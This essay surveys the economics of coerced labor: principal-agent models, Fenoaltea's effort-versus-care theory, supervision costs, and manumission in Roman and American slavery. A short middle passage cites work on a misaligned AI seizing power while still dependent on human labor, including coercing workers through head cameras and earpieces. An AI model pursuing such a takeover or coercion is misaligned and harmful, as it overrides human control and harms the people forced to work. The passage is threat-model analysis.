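# When Coercion Can Extract Labor, and Whether Skilled Maintenance Could Be Forced

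## Coercion, pay and supervision

Labor coercion is the use or threat of force to make people accept work, or terms of work, that they would otherwise refuse. Economists and historians disagree about which kinds of work can be coerced. A man digs a drainage ditch because a guard will beat him if he stops. Under the same threat, a technician looks for a cooling system fault that appears for only a few minutes every week or two. Most people would expect the ditch to get dug, but fewer would trust the cooling system afterwards. The technician can open the panels, close them and report that he found nothing, and the guard cannot tell whether he searched carefully, searched badly, or found the fault and kept quiet about it.

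Why force seems to work better for digging ditches is a separate question from whether anyone may use it. Forced labor is a crime and a violation of human rights, as *Profits and poverty* (Francavilla, Lyon and De Cock, 2024) notes, and it would still be both if it worked perfectly. In the model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011), coercion makes the worker work harder but always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker.

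### Holding people and driving them

For most of history coercion was the normal way to get labor. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite slavery and forced labor in Greece, Egypt and Rome, and feudal dues and services, which were the most important employment relationship in Europe outside the cities until the nineteenth century. Forced labor continues, and Francavilla and colleagues, writing for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labor agency, count 28 million people in it on any given day in 2021.

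Definitions of coerced labor vary in breadth. The ILO's 1930 convention covers work that someone exacts "under the menace of any penalty" from a person who has not volunteered for it. For statistical purposes both the menace and the lack of consent must be present, and the ILO's *Revised draft guidelines concerning the measurement of forced labour* (2018) list many kinds of menace besides violence, including withheld wages, confiscated passports, manipulated debts and threats of deportation. The historian Marcel van der Linden uses a much broader definition in *Coerced labour* (2023). He treats all work done for others and under their direction as coerced, and he regards only one of the ten routes into such work as truly voluntary. He traces this view through Marx back to Aristotle, but it puts the salaried technician and the camp prisoner in one category, which rules out comparing force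 with a salary. The narrower meaning, force or the threat of it, allows that comparison. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call their measure of coercion "guns", but the term also covers guards, seized identity papers and courts that side with the employer.

A coercer can use force for two purposes, which are often confused. Force can keep a worker from leaving, through walls, patrols or a law that sends runaways back. It can also punish him for working slowly or badly, and such a punishment, or the threat of it, is a *pain incentive*. Van der Linden divides every coerced job into entry, the extraction of labor, and exit. Walls and patrols affect entry and exit, while pain incentives affect extraction. Van der Linden suspects that entry and exit matter more for classifying systems of forced labor, and that they largely determine how the work is extracted. For the ditch and the cooling system, though,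 the puzzle is about extraction.

Confining people does not by itself make them work. Van der Linden, citing the sociologist Barrington Moore, notes that even in Nazi concentration camps the guards needed a minimum of cooperation from prisoners to carry out the daily routine. A guard can drag a man to a ditch but can hardly move his arms for him all day. Once the man is confined, force therefore works mostly as a threat to make him suffer if he doesn't dig. He still chooses whether to obey, though someone else has made the terms of that choice terrible.

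Because a coerced worker still makes choices, the coercer may find it worthwhile to pay him. *Ordinary rewards* are pay, privileges, promotion or the prospect of freedom, used to raise performance, and coerced workers have often received them. Slaves for hire in nineteenth-century Brazil looked for work in the streets, owed their owners a fixed weekly sum and kept whatever they earned above it. Owners on the rice and Sea Island cotton plantations of the American southeast used what the National Park Service calls a task system. Each slave had a measured day's work, such as a quarter of an acre for a field hand or perhaps three barrels for a cooper, and could use the rest of the day as he or she chose, often on a garden whose crops could be traded or sold. Some Southern slaveowners paid wages, though no law required it. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, explains that careful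 effort mattered little for picking cotton but a good deal for carpentry, so owners had to offer carpenters something in return.

A coerced worker may be unable to leave and still earn more for a good day than for a bad one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite findings from the American South and from the ILO's modern surveys that coerced laborers often receive incomes close to those of comparable free laborers. In their account, an employer pays for success because he wants hard work, not out of kindness, and he uses coercion to reduce the amount he has to pay.

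### What the coercer cannot see

Economists' standard framework for analyzing coercion, pay and supervision is the *principal-agent problem*. The principal wants something done, and the agent who does it has interests of his own. The principal cannot fully see what the agent does, a problem called hidden action. He sees some result, but it depends on luck as well as effort. A well-dug ditch can collapse in a storm, and a cooling system that nobody has repaired can run for a month without trouble.

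Principals respond by monitoring more closely or by using a proxy for what they cannot observe. CORE Econ's *Contracts, principals, and agents*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of Uber, which may deactivate drivers whose average passenger rating falls below a city's minimum. A coercer's *supervision cost* is whatever he spends to find out whether the work is being done, and done well. For the ditch, this is the wage of one guard who can measure ten meters. The cooling system would need a supervisor who knows about as much as the technician.

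Any arrangement between principal and agent has to meet two conditions. The *participation constraint* is that staying must be at least as good for the worker as his *outside option*, which is what he would get by refusing or escaping. The *incentive constraint* is that the behavior the principal wants must be the worker's own best choice, given the rewards and punishments that follow.

In an example from Rasmusen, an executive can work hard or coast. Working hard is as bad for him as losing 10 in pay, and another job would be worth 5 to him. The firm sees only its profit, which is 400 or nothing. The chance of 400 is 0.9 if he works hard and 0.5 if he coasts. Since hard work raises the chance of success by 0.4, he must be at least 25 better off after success than after failure for the effort to be worthwhile (the incentive constraint). His pay must also average at least 15, to make up for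 the effort and match the other job (the participation constraint).

In theory the firm can meet both exactly, for instance by paying him 55 after a success and fining him 345 after a failure. But he has no wealth to pay a fine, so the firm must create the whole gap in pay through rewards. It pays 25 for success and nothing for failure, which leaves him 12.5 ahead after the cost of his effort, more than double what he could get elsewhere. This is still worthwhile for the firm, which clears 337.5 on average, compared with 195 if it let him coast.

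A worker too poor to pay a fine can still be punished in other ways. Rasmusen gives the example of palanquin-bearers in British India, who carried travelers in covered litters and sometimes abandoned them in desolate country. The bearers were too poor to pay damages, so the draft Indian Penal Code made the abandonment a crime. A private coercer can likewise replace fines with other punishments. Suppose the firm may hurt the executive at no cost to itself and can threaten him with harm if he tries to leave. The numbers are then as follows.

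| Arrangement | After success | After failure | Worker's average payoff | Threat needed to keep him | Firm's average profit before paying for that threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | paid 25 | nothing | 12.5 | none | 337.5 |
| Pay and pain | paid 12.5 | hurt by 12.5 | 0 | 5 | 348.75 |
| Pain only | nothing | hurt by 25 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 360 |

Each row has the same gap of 25, so the man has the same incentive to work in each. The rows differ in what it takes to keep him from leaving. He would stay for the bottom row only if leaving were worse, so the firm must first lower the value of his outside option by 17.5. If guards and patrols cost more than 22.5, the difference in profit between the top and bottom rows, the firm earns more by using pay alone. In the middle row, the man is both paid and coerced.

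In the bottom row, a man who works hard still fails one time in ten, and he is hurt for it because the coercer sees only a noisy result. If the coercer could see everything, the threat would be enough and he would never have to carry it out. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that this holds in the standard models generally. On this view, frequent whippings in a historical record are partly a sign of how little the overseer could see. The example also assumes that effort is all the worker has to give, and that it eventually shows up to some degree in profit.

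### Effort, care and four explanations

Work on the ditch comes close to fitting that assumption. It is an *effort-intensive task*, one whose output depends mainly on how hard the worker works. Finding the fault is a *care-intensive task*, one whose output depends mainly on attention, judgment and goodwill, and in which carelessness is damaging. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea draws this distinction in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, where his model compares supervision and pain incentives with ordinary rewards in the two kinds of work.

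Most jobs require both effort and care. The ditch digger has to get the slope right and may be working near a buried gas main. The technician has to haul off heavy covers and stay awake at three in the morning, and a threat might well help with that part. The cooper's three barrels a day measure effort fairly well, but a leaky barrel is counted with the rest until somebody fills it. It is usually more sensible to ask how much of a job depends on care, and how soon carelessness shows, than to classify the job as one or the other.

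Van der Linden argues that how hard and how well people work depends on a mixture of compensation, coercion and commitment. Commitment includes pride in one's craft, loyalty and pleasure in the work. He thinks coercion can enforce discipline but can hardly make anyone more creative, and he finds that slaves and debt laborers worked mainly under coercion and compensation, seldom out of commitment. Coercion would therefore be a poor way to get careful work if such work requires commitment, which is disputed.

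There are four competing explanations. Fenoaltea argues that the pain itself is the problem, because punishment can drive exertion but spoils the attention and goodwill that careful work depends on. Another view is that force works even on careful tasks, but only where the coercer can easily check the result. *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe, 1990) argues that pain falls on people whose outside options are bad. On this view, skilled workers avoid whipping largely because they have somewhere else to go. The *Domar hypothesis*, named after the economist Evsey Domar, concerns whole economies more than single jobs. It holds that slavery and serfdom arise where labor is scarce relative to land and the state sides with landowners.

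Comparing a ditch-digger with a technician cannot show which explanation is right, because the two differ in nearly every relevant way. The technician's work needs more care, is harder to check, and depends on a rare skill that other employers would pay for. Distinguishing the explanations requires cases where these factors occur separately, such as careful work that is easy to inspect, or highly skilled people who have nowhere to flee.

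Some recent work considers AI as a possible coercer. Some researchers worry that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals at odds with those of the people it is supposed to serve, might try to seize power while it still depended on people to keep its chips, electricity and cooling running. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which that dependence would end, when an AI population could survive and grow without human labor. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of workers. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would become important to any account of an AI takeover.

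She also raises the possibility of unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that such a society could exist in theory, at least a decade before robots could do everything people do, but he thinks it would need tens of millions of people and hopes they would not put up with it. In principal-agent terms, the headset would both supply the know-how and make workers easier to supervise, though how much easier depends on the job. A camera would show whether a technician opened the right panel, but not whether he heard a pump change pitch and decided not to mention it.

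## The view that punishment brings effort but not care

In 1984, Fenoaltea tried to explain why some slaveowners relied on the whip while others paid their slaves and in time freed them. He argued that a man who fears a beating will dig faster than he would for any wage worth paying him, but will probably prune a vine badly.

At some point a free worker prefers rest to more money, and an employer has to pay him much more to work harder. But a worker who can avoid pain only by digging faster may keep going until he is exhausted. Fenoaltea thinks this explains why free workers could not compete with slaves on the plantations of the American South, which had puzzled other economists.

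The threat works only while someone is there to see the digger slow down, so the owner has to pay for close supervision. The prospect of pain also makes people anxious, and anxiety makes them careless, as Dari-Mattiacci summarizes the argument in *Slavery and Freedom*. Punishment makes people angry too, and Fenoaltea notes that anger helps with physical work but not with mental work. An angry worker may also do damage on purpose. If he cuts a vine too hard, the owner may not find out until the next harvest, and may then blame the weather.

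A worker who expects a reward for a good harvest has some reason to look after the vines when nobody is watching. He costs less to supervise, but he doesn't work as hard as a frightened man, and he gets part of the harvest. An owner who cares only about profit will therefore use pain where slack work is easy to see and carelessness costs little, and rewards where the reverse is true.

### An invented example

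As a made-up example, suppose a gang produces 100 under the whip and the owner spends 20 on supervision. If he rewards the same people instead, they produce 70 and he pays them 15. Let *s* be what he would lose if nobody took any care. He loses all of *s* with the whipped gang, which takes no care, and a tenth of *s* with the rewarded workers, who are careful most of the time.

| Work | Cost of complete carelessness (*s*) | Owner's gain with pain (100 − 20 − *s*) | Owner's gain with rewards (70 − 15 − *s*/10) |
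|---|---|---|---|
| Digging ditches | 5 | 75 | 54.5 |
| Break-even point | about 28 | about 52 | about 52 |
| Tending vines | 60 | 20 | 49 |

Before accounting for carelessness, pain is ahead by 25 (80 against 55). Each unit of *s* reduces that lead by 0.9, so the lead disappears when *s* reaches 25 ÷ 0.9, or about 28.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the workers are scattered over a hillside and supervision costs 40 instead of 20, the owner should switch from the whip to rewards once *s* passes about 6. If supervision still costs 20 but fear does less harm, so that the whipped gang loses only half of *s*, the whip earns 50 on the vines and rewards earn 49. The case for rewards in the vineyard therefore depends on how badly fear spoils attention, and the size of that effect is an assumption in the example.

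### From silver mines to commercial agents

Mining resembles ditch-digging in that the work is exhausting, an overseer can weigh the ore, and an unskilled carrier can do little damage. Fenoaltea points to the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, where in the late colonial period unfree workers carried and ground the ore while the skilled pick-men at the seam were all free. The comparison is useful because both groups worked in the same industry and place. But the pick-men could presumably also sell their skill elsewhere, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain coercion by such differences in workers' alternatives.

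Owners of gold mines in the Chocó region of Colombia freed slave miners at high rates, which looks like an exception to this view. Fenoaltea replies that these were placer mines, where workers separate gold from loose gravel instead of cutting it out of rock, and that this work takes more care than effort.

Gang labor on plantations also suits the whip, because the workers could do little damage to what they worked with. Using other historians' figures for 1860, Fenoaltea estimates that the average American slave worked with about $600 of land, buildings, animals and equipment. Most of this was the value of the land and of the work done to clear and drain it, which a careless or vengeful worker could hardly harm. The part a slave could harm was worth about $200, a quarter of the price of an average slave and an eighth of the price of a prime field hand.

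A Roman vineyard had far more invested in it per worker than the cotton plantation. Planting and preparing one *iugerum* of vines, about a quarter of a hectare, cost about 2,000 sesterces, roughly the price of an ordinary slave. One man could tend about five *iugera*, so the improvements in his care were worth about five times his own price. Fenoaltea's more cautious comparison allows for up to four dependents per worker. Even then, the improvements were worth about as much per head as a slave, compared with a quarter of a slave's price on the cotton plantation. Some of the cost was for digging that nobody could undo, but the estate's buildings, tools and animals were also at risk.

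The Roman farming writer Columella gave advice that fits these numbers. He disapproved of using chain gangs and imprisoned debtors, wanted overseers who could manage men without cruelty, and recommended keeping slaves in the infirmary even if they were only pretending to be ill. This shows what one expert thought landowners should do, and actual owners may have been harsher.

Vineyards also needed ditches, and Fenoaltea suggests that the owner of an established estate might have profited from hiring an outside gang for them, because he couldn't drive his own slaves with pain without risking their goodwill later. On this view, a worker punished in one task stays resentful in the next, so an owner can't simply use the whip for the rough half of a man's job and rewards for the delicate half.

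Rowing a galley seems to take only exertion, but the best arrangement of the oars required skilled oarsmen, so a commander who used unskilled captives gave up some performance. Fenoaltea adds that the choice between free and slave crews also depended on whether the fleet was permanent, how long the campaigning season lasted and whether the rowers had to fight. The distinction between effort and care explains only part of this case, as he acknowledges.

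He expects managers to use rewards in workshops. He reads the evidence on the slave ironworks of Maryland and Virginia as showing that their managers preferred incentive payments to the whip, like managers in other industries but unlike those in mines.

Domestic service is harder to classify because it is unpleasant but also depends on trust. Fenoaltea argues that households relied on slaves because free people tend to leave unpleasant work once they have better options. But a cook or a nurse can do great harm unnoticed, so he expects owners to motivate household slaves with rewards, and he cites Roman evidence that owners freed servants for loyal service.

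The case for rewards is clearest for the commercial agent, who buys, sells and collects money for his owner, because the owner may be in another city. Fenoaltea cites Xenophon's *Oeconomicus*, a Greek dialogue on running an estate, in which a landowner says he wins his bailiff's loyalty by rewarding him when things go well.

Even if rewards work better in such jobs, Roman law gave owners a reason to use slaves as agents, according to a passage by Fenoaltea that the blog post *serfdom versus slavery* (2015) reproduces. The law barely recognized agents or companies, but it treated a slave as an extension of his master, so money paid to the slave counted as money paid to the master. Owners therefore used slaves as agents even where slaves were generally scarce.

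Other scholars give more general reasons for putting slaves in skilled or trusted work. Hanes (1996), in *Turnover Cost and the Distribution of Slave Labor in Anglo-America*, argues that slaves were concentrated in domestic service, farming and ironworks because free workers who quit those jobs were especially costly to replace, and slaves couldn't quit. Vala Elias Pimentel de Oliveira (2017), in *Coercion and integration*, finds that slaves tended to do either the simplest tasks or the most complex ones. This finding conflicts with the claim that slavery suits only crude work, but not with Fenoaltea's claim, which is about how owners got work out of the slaves they had. His claim is compatible with large numbers of slaves in skilled jobs, so long as their owners paid them or held out the hope of freedom.

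### Whom owners freed

If Fenoaltea is right, owners would have freed slaves in careful work, such as artisans and household servants, because they managed these slaves through rewards and freedom was one of the largest rewards they could offer. They would seldom have freed miners and plantation hands, because a master who relies on the whip has no need to offer freedom.

Some slaves bought their freedom with savings and others received it for good service, but Fenoaltea sees little real difference between the two. A slave's savings legally belonged to his master, who could have taken them at any time, so even freedom the slave bought was always a gift of sorts. Freedom given for good service was also something he had earned. Household servants had few chances to earn money, so they would normally have received freedom without paying. Often they had to go on serving the same household afterwards,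 but they were now legal persons and could no longer be given the punishments reserved for slaves.

The argument implies an exception for agents, because an owner who freed his agent lost the legal advantage of having a slave act for him. Fenoaltea therefore expects slave agents to have stayed in slavery longer than other slaves managed by rewards. For this reason, he doesn't conclude from the case of a farm manager who died a slave at 60 that country slaves rarely became free. Similarly, historians can't use a list of freed people's trades to work out what slaves in general did, because it will contain too many artisans and too few miners.

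This account also let Fenoaltea answer the economist John Moes, who had argued that owners could profit by letting slaves buy their freedom, so slavery would tend to dissolve over time. Fenoaltea thought this held only for work in which rewards work better than pain, and that plantation work was not of this kind. Moes had cited two planters who let slaves buy their freedom. Fenoaltea traced the sources and found that both were almost certainly the same man, John McDonogh of Louisiana, who ran a brickyard, construction and real estate business with slaves who were skilled builders. McDonogh had also refused $5,000 for a slave to whom he had promised freedom for $600, which looks more like philanthropy than profit-seeking.

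### Bonuses and penalties for free workers

An employer can fine or dismiss free workers but can't whip them. Fenoaltea applies the same reasoning to them, with penalties in place of pain and bonuses in place of ordinary rewards.

A job that pays $30 with a $10 penalty for missing a target pays the same as a job that pays $20 with a $10 bonus for reaching it. But Nosenzo (2016), in *Employee incentives*, notes that people are consistently more sensitive to losses than to gains. Fenoaltea draws on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the same idea. If losses hurt more, the penalty contract should get more exertion out of people and also make them more anxious. Employers should then prefer penalties for heavy, simple work and bonuses for careful work, even when both contracts pay the same.

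Fenoaltea gives an example from the Watertown Arsenal, a US Army factory in Massachusetts that adopted "scientific management" before the First World War. The foreman of the machine shop complained that under the new methods, the more often managers punished men for mistakes, "the more terror-stricken they are". The men became afraid they could not read the technical drawings correctly. His account fits Fenoaltea's argument, but it is one foreman's opinion, and he also complained that the changes made his own work harder.

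Robert Owen's cotton mills in Britain and the Codrington plantations in Barbados offer another comparison. Owen banned the beating of children and still made high profits year after year, mainly, in one historian's view, because he won his workers' cooperation. A missionary society ran the Codrington estates and tried to build ties of affection between masters and slaves, but the attempt failed, and drivers were still using whips in the fields in 1827. Mild management worked in the mills but not in the cane fields, as Fenoaltea would predict. However, the two experiments differed in many other ways, including who ran them and whether the workers were free, as only Owen's were.

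Dismissal is a harsher punishment when other jobs are harder to find. Fenoaltea uses this to explain why large estates in medieval England and modern Italy employed supervised day laborers when there was a surplus of labor. Fear of unemployment partly took the place of the whip used on slave plantations. When labor became scarce, as it did after the Black Death and, in Italy, after the First World War, large estates came under pressure to break up into smaller holdings. He accepts that new farming methods may also help explain when landowners used wage labor on large estates.

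He extends the argument to employers' growing paternalism in his own time, citing 1981 press reports on Delta Air Lines and Japanese industry. A careless aircraft mechanic can do far more damage than a careless field hand, so there is less to gain from frightening him. This case is close to that of the technician and the cooling system.

### Telling care from effort

A skeptic could say that the theory is circular. If the only evidence that a job needs care is that owners used rewards to get it done, the claim that owners use rewards for careful work is true by definition. Some of Fenoaltea's cases seem open to this objection. The Chocó miners gained their freedom too often to fit the theory, and he reclassified their mining as careful work. Children in the early cotton mills were beaten and worked extremely long hours, and he takes the long hours as a sign that employers did not expect sustained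 care from them. A defender could probably explain away almost any exception in this way.

Fenoaltea has a good reply, because his definitions don't depend on how the owner treats his workers. He compares care and effort to capital and labor. Economists can tell whether an industry is capital-intensive from how its output depends on machines and workers, without knowing what anyone earns. In the same way, one could plot every combination of care and effort that would produce a given harvest. A job is effort-intensive if it takes a large increase in care to make up for a small drop in effort, and care-intensive if it takes a large increase in effort to make up for a small drop in care.

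He also makes the empirical claim that how much a job depends on care varies with the amount of land and capital each worker handles. The figures for cotton and vines are a test of this claim, and they can be calculated from prices and planting costs without knowing how often an overseer used the whip. The Chocó case is also less suspicious than it looks, because one can check whether a mine works loose gravel or solid rock without knowing how many miners went free.

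One weakness of the comparison with capital and labor is that an economist can count machines and workers separately, but care and effort come from the same person at the same time, and a tired worker is usually careless. Separating care from effort requires a different measure of each, such as the weight of grapes a man picks and the number of vines he damages. The calculation of capital at risk also leaves out a lot of careful work. A commercial agent, for example, may handle little property that he could break, but his work depends on judgment and honesty.

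Sailing ships are harder to explain with this theory. Sailors needed skill and attention, yet navies kept them under harsh discipline. Fenoaltea's explanation is that everyone on board depended on each man's willingness to take serious risks, and that escape from a ship at sea is almost impossible. Both points are reasonable, but neither concerns whether the work takes effort or care, so that distinction can't be the whole explanation. Sailors are also a closer match than field hands for a technician who can't leave the plant.

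### How much fear spoils attention

Fenoaltea's argument depends mostly on the claim that pain makes people careless. He supports it with research on arousal, the bodily and mental alertness that fear and anger increase. According to that research, too much arousal makes performance worse. He also cites the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who wrote that only 20 to 25 percent of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles at all, despite their training.

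This supports a weaker claim than the one he needs. Soldiers under fire face sudden death, while a slave or a prisoner usually lives for years under a threat he partly understands. Fenoaltea himself notes that field slaves could ordinarily avoid punishment by working hard enough, and a threat a man knows how to avoid probably leaves him calmer than a bombardment does. The research he cites suggests that very strong fear ruins difficult work, but it does not show how strong the threat can get before the damage outweighs the extra effort. That number decided the vineyard case in the example.

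Saccal (2021), in *Efficiency wage (and slavery) efficiency*, points out that Fenoaltea's argument had no mathematical formulation and supplies one. The model assumes that productivity in careful work rises with pay but not with punishment, and that productivity in effort-based work rises with punishment but not with pay. Its conclusion that employers should use punishment for effort and rewards for care follows directly from these assumptions. The model therefore clarifies what must be true for the theory to work, but adds no evidence that any of it is true. Saccal also includes a class of diligent workers who respond equally well to punishment and pay in either kind of job. If most workers were like that, employers would have no reason to match the incentive to the task.

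The best defense of Fenoaltea's argument is that it doesn't need to rely on anxiety alone. Even a calm worker may resent someone who beats him, and may damage a vine if he can do it without anyone finding out. This explanation assumes very little about psychology. Anxiety might make a technician miss a change in the sound of a pump, and resentment might keep him from reporting it.

But resentment leads to sabotage only if the worker can hide it, so the real obstacle may be what the coercer can't see. If an overseer could detect every careless cut immediately and knew who made it, a resentful worker would have to be careful to avoid punishment, but an anxious one would still make mistakes, perhaps more than before. If Fenoaltea is right about anxiety, better surveillance would help the coercer only a little. Dari-Mattiacci takes the opposite view. He accepts that Roman masters tended to use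 punishment for simple tasks and rewards for complex ones, but he attributes this to information rather than motivation. He also thinks this better explains why masters often used both rewards and physical punishment in the same careful job.

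## The view that what can be observed sets the limit

Some economists think force fails at careful work only because carelessness is hard to see, not because fear spoils attention, as Fenoaltea argued. A coercer can punish only the carelessness he detects. If he could check every cut on a vine as easily as he can measure a ditch, a threat would get him well-pruned vines too.

### The cost of watching

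In *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, Yoram Barzel (1977) first imagined a world in which watching workers cost nothing. A free man in that world would give up some pay to work at a more comfortable pace. An owner gains nothing from his slave's comfort, so he would raise the pace and add hours until one more hour produced no more than the extra food it required. He would feed the slave more than a free man of the same strength ate, to sustain the extra work, but leave him nothing beyond what kept him productive.

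Barzel took most of his evidence from Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's *Time on the Cross* (1974). They found that southern farms with slaves were 28 percent more efficient than free southern farms, and that slaves ate over 10 percent more calories than free people. Other historians dispute the efficiency figure. Fogel and Engerman credited the plantations' organization and the quality of the workers. Barzel's simpler explanation was that slaves could not refuse the pace of work in the big cotton gangs. Free workers could, and they stayed out of the gangs even though the gangs' output could have supported higher wages.

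Fenoaltea would accept most of this. He and Barzel disagree once supervision costs something, because Barzel never assumes that fear makes people work badly. In Barzel's account, the slave does as little as he can get away with. The owner catches some of the shirking and tolerates the rest, because beyond a certain point another overseer costs more than he brings in.

Owners had to police what slaves consumed as well as how they worked. A slave with cash might spend it on whiskey rather than on what kept him fit for field work, so owners issued food, clothing and housing instead of money. Barzel doubts that they did so for convenience, because they went to a good deal of trouble over it. The traveler Frederick Law Olmsted described plantations that sometimes gave out rations on Wednesdays, so that slaves could not sell them for whiskey on Sunday. One manager sold his slaves flour below the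 wholesale price and offered the local liquor sellers far more than their land was worth to move away.

An owner can check the work by watching the worker or by inspecting the result. Watching has to go on all day. In one of Olmsted's accounts, field hands stopped whenever the overseer rode to the far end of the line and started again when he turned back. Inspecting the result takes less time, but the inspector has to judge quality as well as quantity.

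Olmsted also saw women burning off a field to kill leftover weed and rice seed. Normally each had a set area to burn in a day. Heavy rain had made some patches harder to burn than others, so this time they worked by the day, while a driver walked among them to make sure they left nothing unburned. They burned the ground well enough but covered no more than a quarter of the usual area. The wet ground must explain part of the shortfall, though the owner thought they had been lazy.

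Barzel explains in the same way why owners using the task system gave the same daily quota to people who differed a lot in strength. If an owner had based each person's quota on what he thought that person could do, everyone would have had a reason to look weak, and a customary quota removed that reason. The strongest sometimes finished by two in the afternoon, so the owner lost labor he might have used. The weakest could work themselves to exhaustion, and Barzel thinks some died of it. Owners reduced the mismatch by sorting field workers into quarter-hands, half-hands, three-quarter hands and full hands.

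Barzel concludes that slavery lasted only where a slave's output, after subtracting the cost of supervision, still exceeded a free worker's, which rules out occupations that are costly to supervise. He admits that some of his evidence consists of examples that fit the theory, not tests he chose in advance.

### Letting slaves keep the surplus

Slaves did work as carpenters and tailors in towns, often far from any overseer. Instead of watching them, owners commonly charged them a fixed fee, as they did with slaves for hire in Brazil.

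Suppose an owner closely supervises an enslaved carpenter. The carpenter's work brings in 120 a year, supervision costs 40 and his keep costs 30, so the owner clears 50. If the owner instead charges him 60 a year and leaves him to work unsupervised, the carpenter might earn 140, live on 45 and save 35. The owner is better off by 10 a year. If the carpenter's price is 500, or ten years of the owner's original profit, he can buy his freedom in a little over fourteen years, and the owner can buy a replacement with the money.

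The fee also gives the worker a reason to do good work, even if the owner knows nothing about its quality. A carpenter whose doors stick will lose customers, and the loss is his because he keeps what he earns above the fee. Since the customers judge the work, the owner doesn't have to pay anyone to inspect it.

Barzel argues that if owners could have watched slaves at no cost, they would have driven them to their limit, and a slave's price would have reflected that limit. A man who borrowed the money to buy himself would then have had to work just as hard for the rest of his life to repay it. But some skilled slaves bought their freedom within ten years, which Barzel takes as a sign that their owners had been getting much less out of them than they could produce.

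One of Olmsted's stories fits this. An estate's executor told him about a slave who should have earned $150 a year but brought in $18 and cost $45 in medical bills. The executor offered him his freedom for about $400, and the man soon paid it by working extra hours in a tobacco factory, with some help from his free brother. But the story also shows why owners might refuse such deals. A slave who hopes to buy himself gains by looking worthless, and the archdeacon of Barbados gave that as one reason for resistance to self-purchase. If other slaves heard about the deal and began to work badly too, the owner could lose more than he made from the sale.

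Ronald Findlay's *Slavery, Incentives, and Manumission* (1975) presents a formal model of how a slave owner combines supervision and reward. *Manumission* is the freeing of a slave by the owner, often as a reward or by purchase. In the model, the owner can get more work by spending on supervision or by letting the slave keep part of what he produces, and profits most when the last dollar spent on either brings in the same amount. The slave can consume his share now or save it to buy his freedom sooner, so the life he expects after slavery affects how hard he works before it.

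*Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia* reports a pattern that fits this view. Owners freed their more productive slaves at younger ages than their less productive ones, although productive slaves were worth more to keep. The paper's proposed explanation is that productive slaves could expect better work once free, so they tried harder to buy their freedom.

A slave saving to buy his freedom also has to believe that his owner will not raise the price or take the money. In Louisiana under Spanish rule, a slave could sue for freedom if he had enough to compensate his owner, and assessors set the price if the two disagreed. The United States ended that right after taking over in 1803. *Capitalism and Freedom*, Cole's study of Louisiana records up to 1820, finds that manumissions then fell by about two-thirds relative to slave sales. Slaves had paid roughly the market price for their freedom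 under Spain, and afterwards they paid about a fifth more. One of Cole's two estimates of that premium rests on only 58 manumissions in the American period, and when Cole picked years at random to stand in for American rule, a premium at least that large turned up about 7 percent of the time. The fall in manumissions is more convincing, though American restrictions on freeing slaves probably contributed to it too. If no court can hold a coercer to his promises, they may get him little extra work.

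### When rewards are cheaper than pain

Barzel explains why an owner might stop supervising, but he says less about why the owner of a slave whose work is hard to watch would not simply punish him when things went wrong. In *Slavery and Information* (2013), Dari-Mattiacci argues that the slave knows things about his work that his master does not, and that the wider this gap is, the more the master needs to offer rewards, including freedom.

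A simple numerical example shows how a gap in information can have this effect without any psychological assumptions. Suppose that doing a job properly is as unpleasant for a slave as losing 9 in pay. The owner judges him by a report that is good or bad partly by luck. A unit of reward costs the owner 1, while a unit of pain costs him 2 because an injured man loses days of work and may fetch a lower price.

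| | Digging a ditch | Running a shop in another town |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good report if he does the job properly | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of a good report if he does not | 5% | 40% |
| Gap between good and bad treatment needed to make him do it properly | 10 | 45 |
| Owner's average cost if he punishes bad reports | 1 | 36 |
| Owner's average cost if he rewards good reports | 9.5 | 27 |

Threatening a slave who digs ditches costs the owner almost nothing, because a man who digs is rarely punished. In the workshop, bad reports are common even when the slave does everything right. The owner therefore needs a much harsher punishment to make honest work worthwhile, and a slave who has done nothing wrong still receives it four times in ten. Rewards are expensive too, but they don't harm the slave.

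The result depends on how much the owner loses by inflicting pain. If he lost only 1 per unit of pain, punishment in the shop would cost him 18 on average, less than rewards would. Punishment remains less expensive as long as that loss is below 1.5 per unit. An owner who has paid to train his shopkeeper therefore has more reason to use rewards than one who can replace a captive cheaply. A coercer who did not care what happened to his workers might use pain even where he could see very little of their work.

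Freedom is a convenient reward for work whose results the owner sees late, sees mixed with luck, or can't judge because he doesn't know what a good result would have been. Running a distant farm or trading on the owner's account fits all three descriptions, while carrying ore fits none. An owner can learn little about a slave's honesty from one year's accounts but much more from ten years' accounts, and he can wait that long before deciding whether to free him. He also loses less if he keeps his promise when the slave is old.

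Dari-Mattiacci reports that in both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves in jobs with a wide information gap were more likely to become free. For Rome, this fits Temin's argument in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* (2001) that manumission was frequent enough to give slaves a reason to cooperate with their owners. The American South fits less well. Cole notes that manumission was rare there even among skilled slaves and those in careful but unskilled work, such as looking after animals. Cole raises this as an objection to Fenoaltea, but it applies equally to Dari-Mattiacci, since both expect owners to have rewarded such people. Cole suggests that racism and white fears of a free Black population stopped owners from making deals that would have been profitable. If so, manumission was rare in the South more because of politics than because of incentives.

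### Quantity seen, quality unseen

A coercer may see one part of a job clearly and another part not at all, a common problem that a single good or bad report leaves out. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analyze this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They suppose that a worker divides his attention between two activities. An hour on either is equally tiring, so he puts his next hour wherever it benefits him more.

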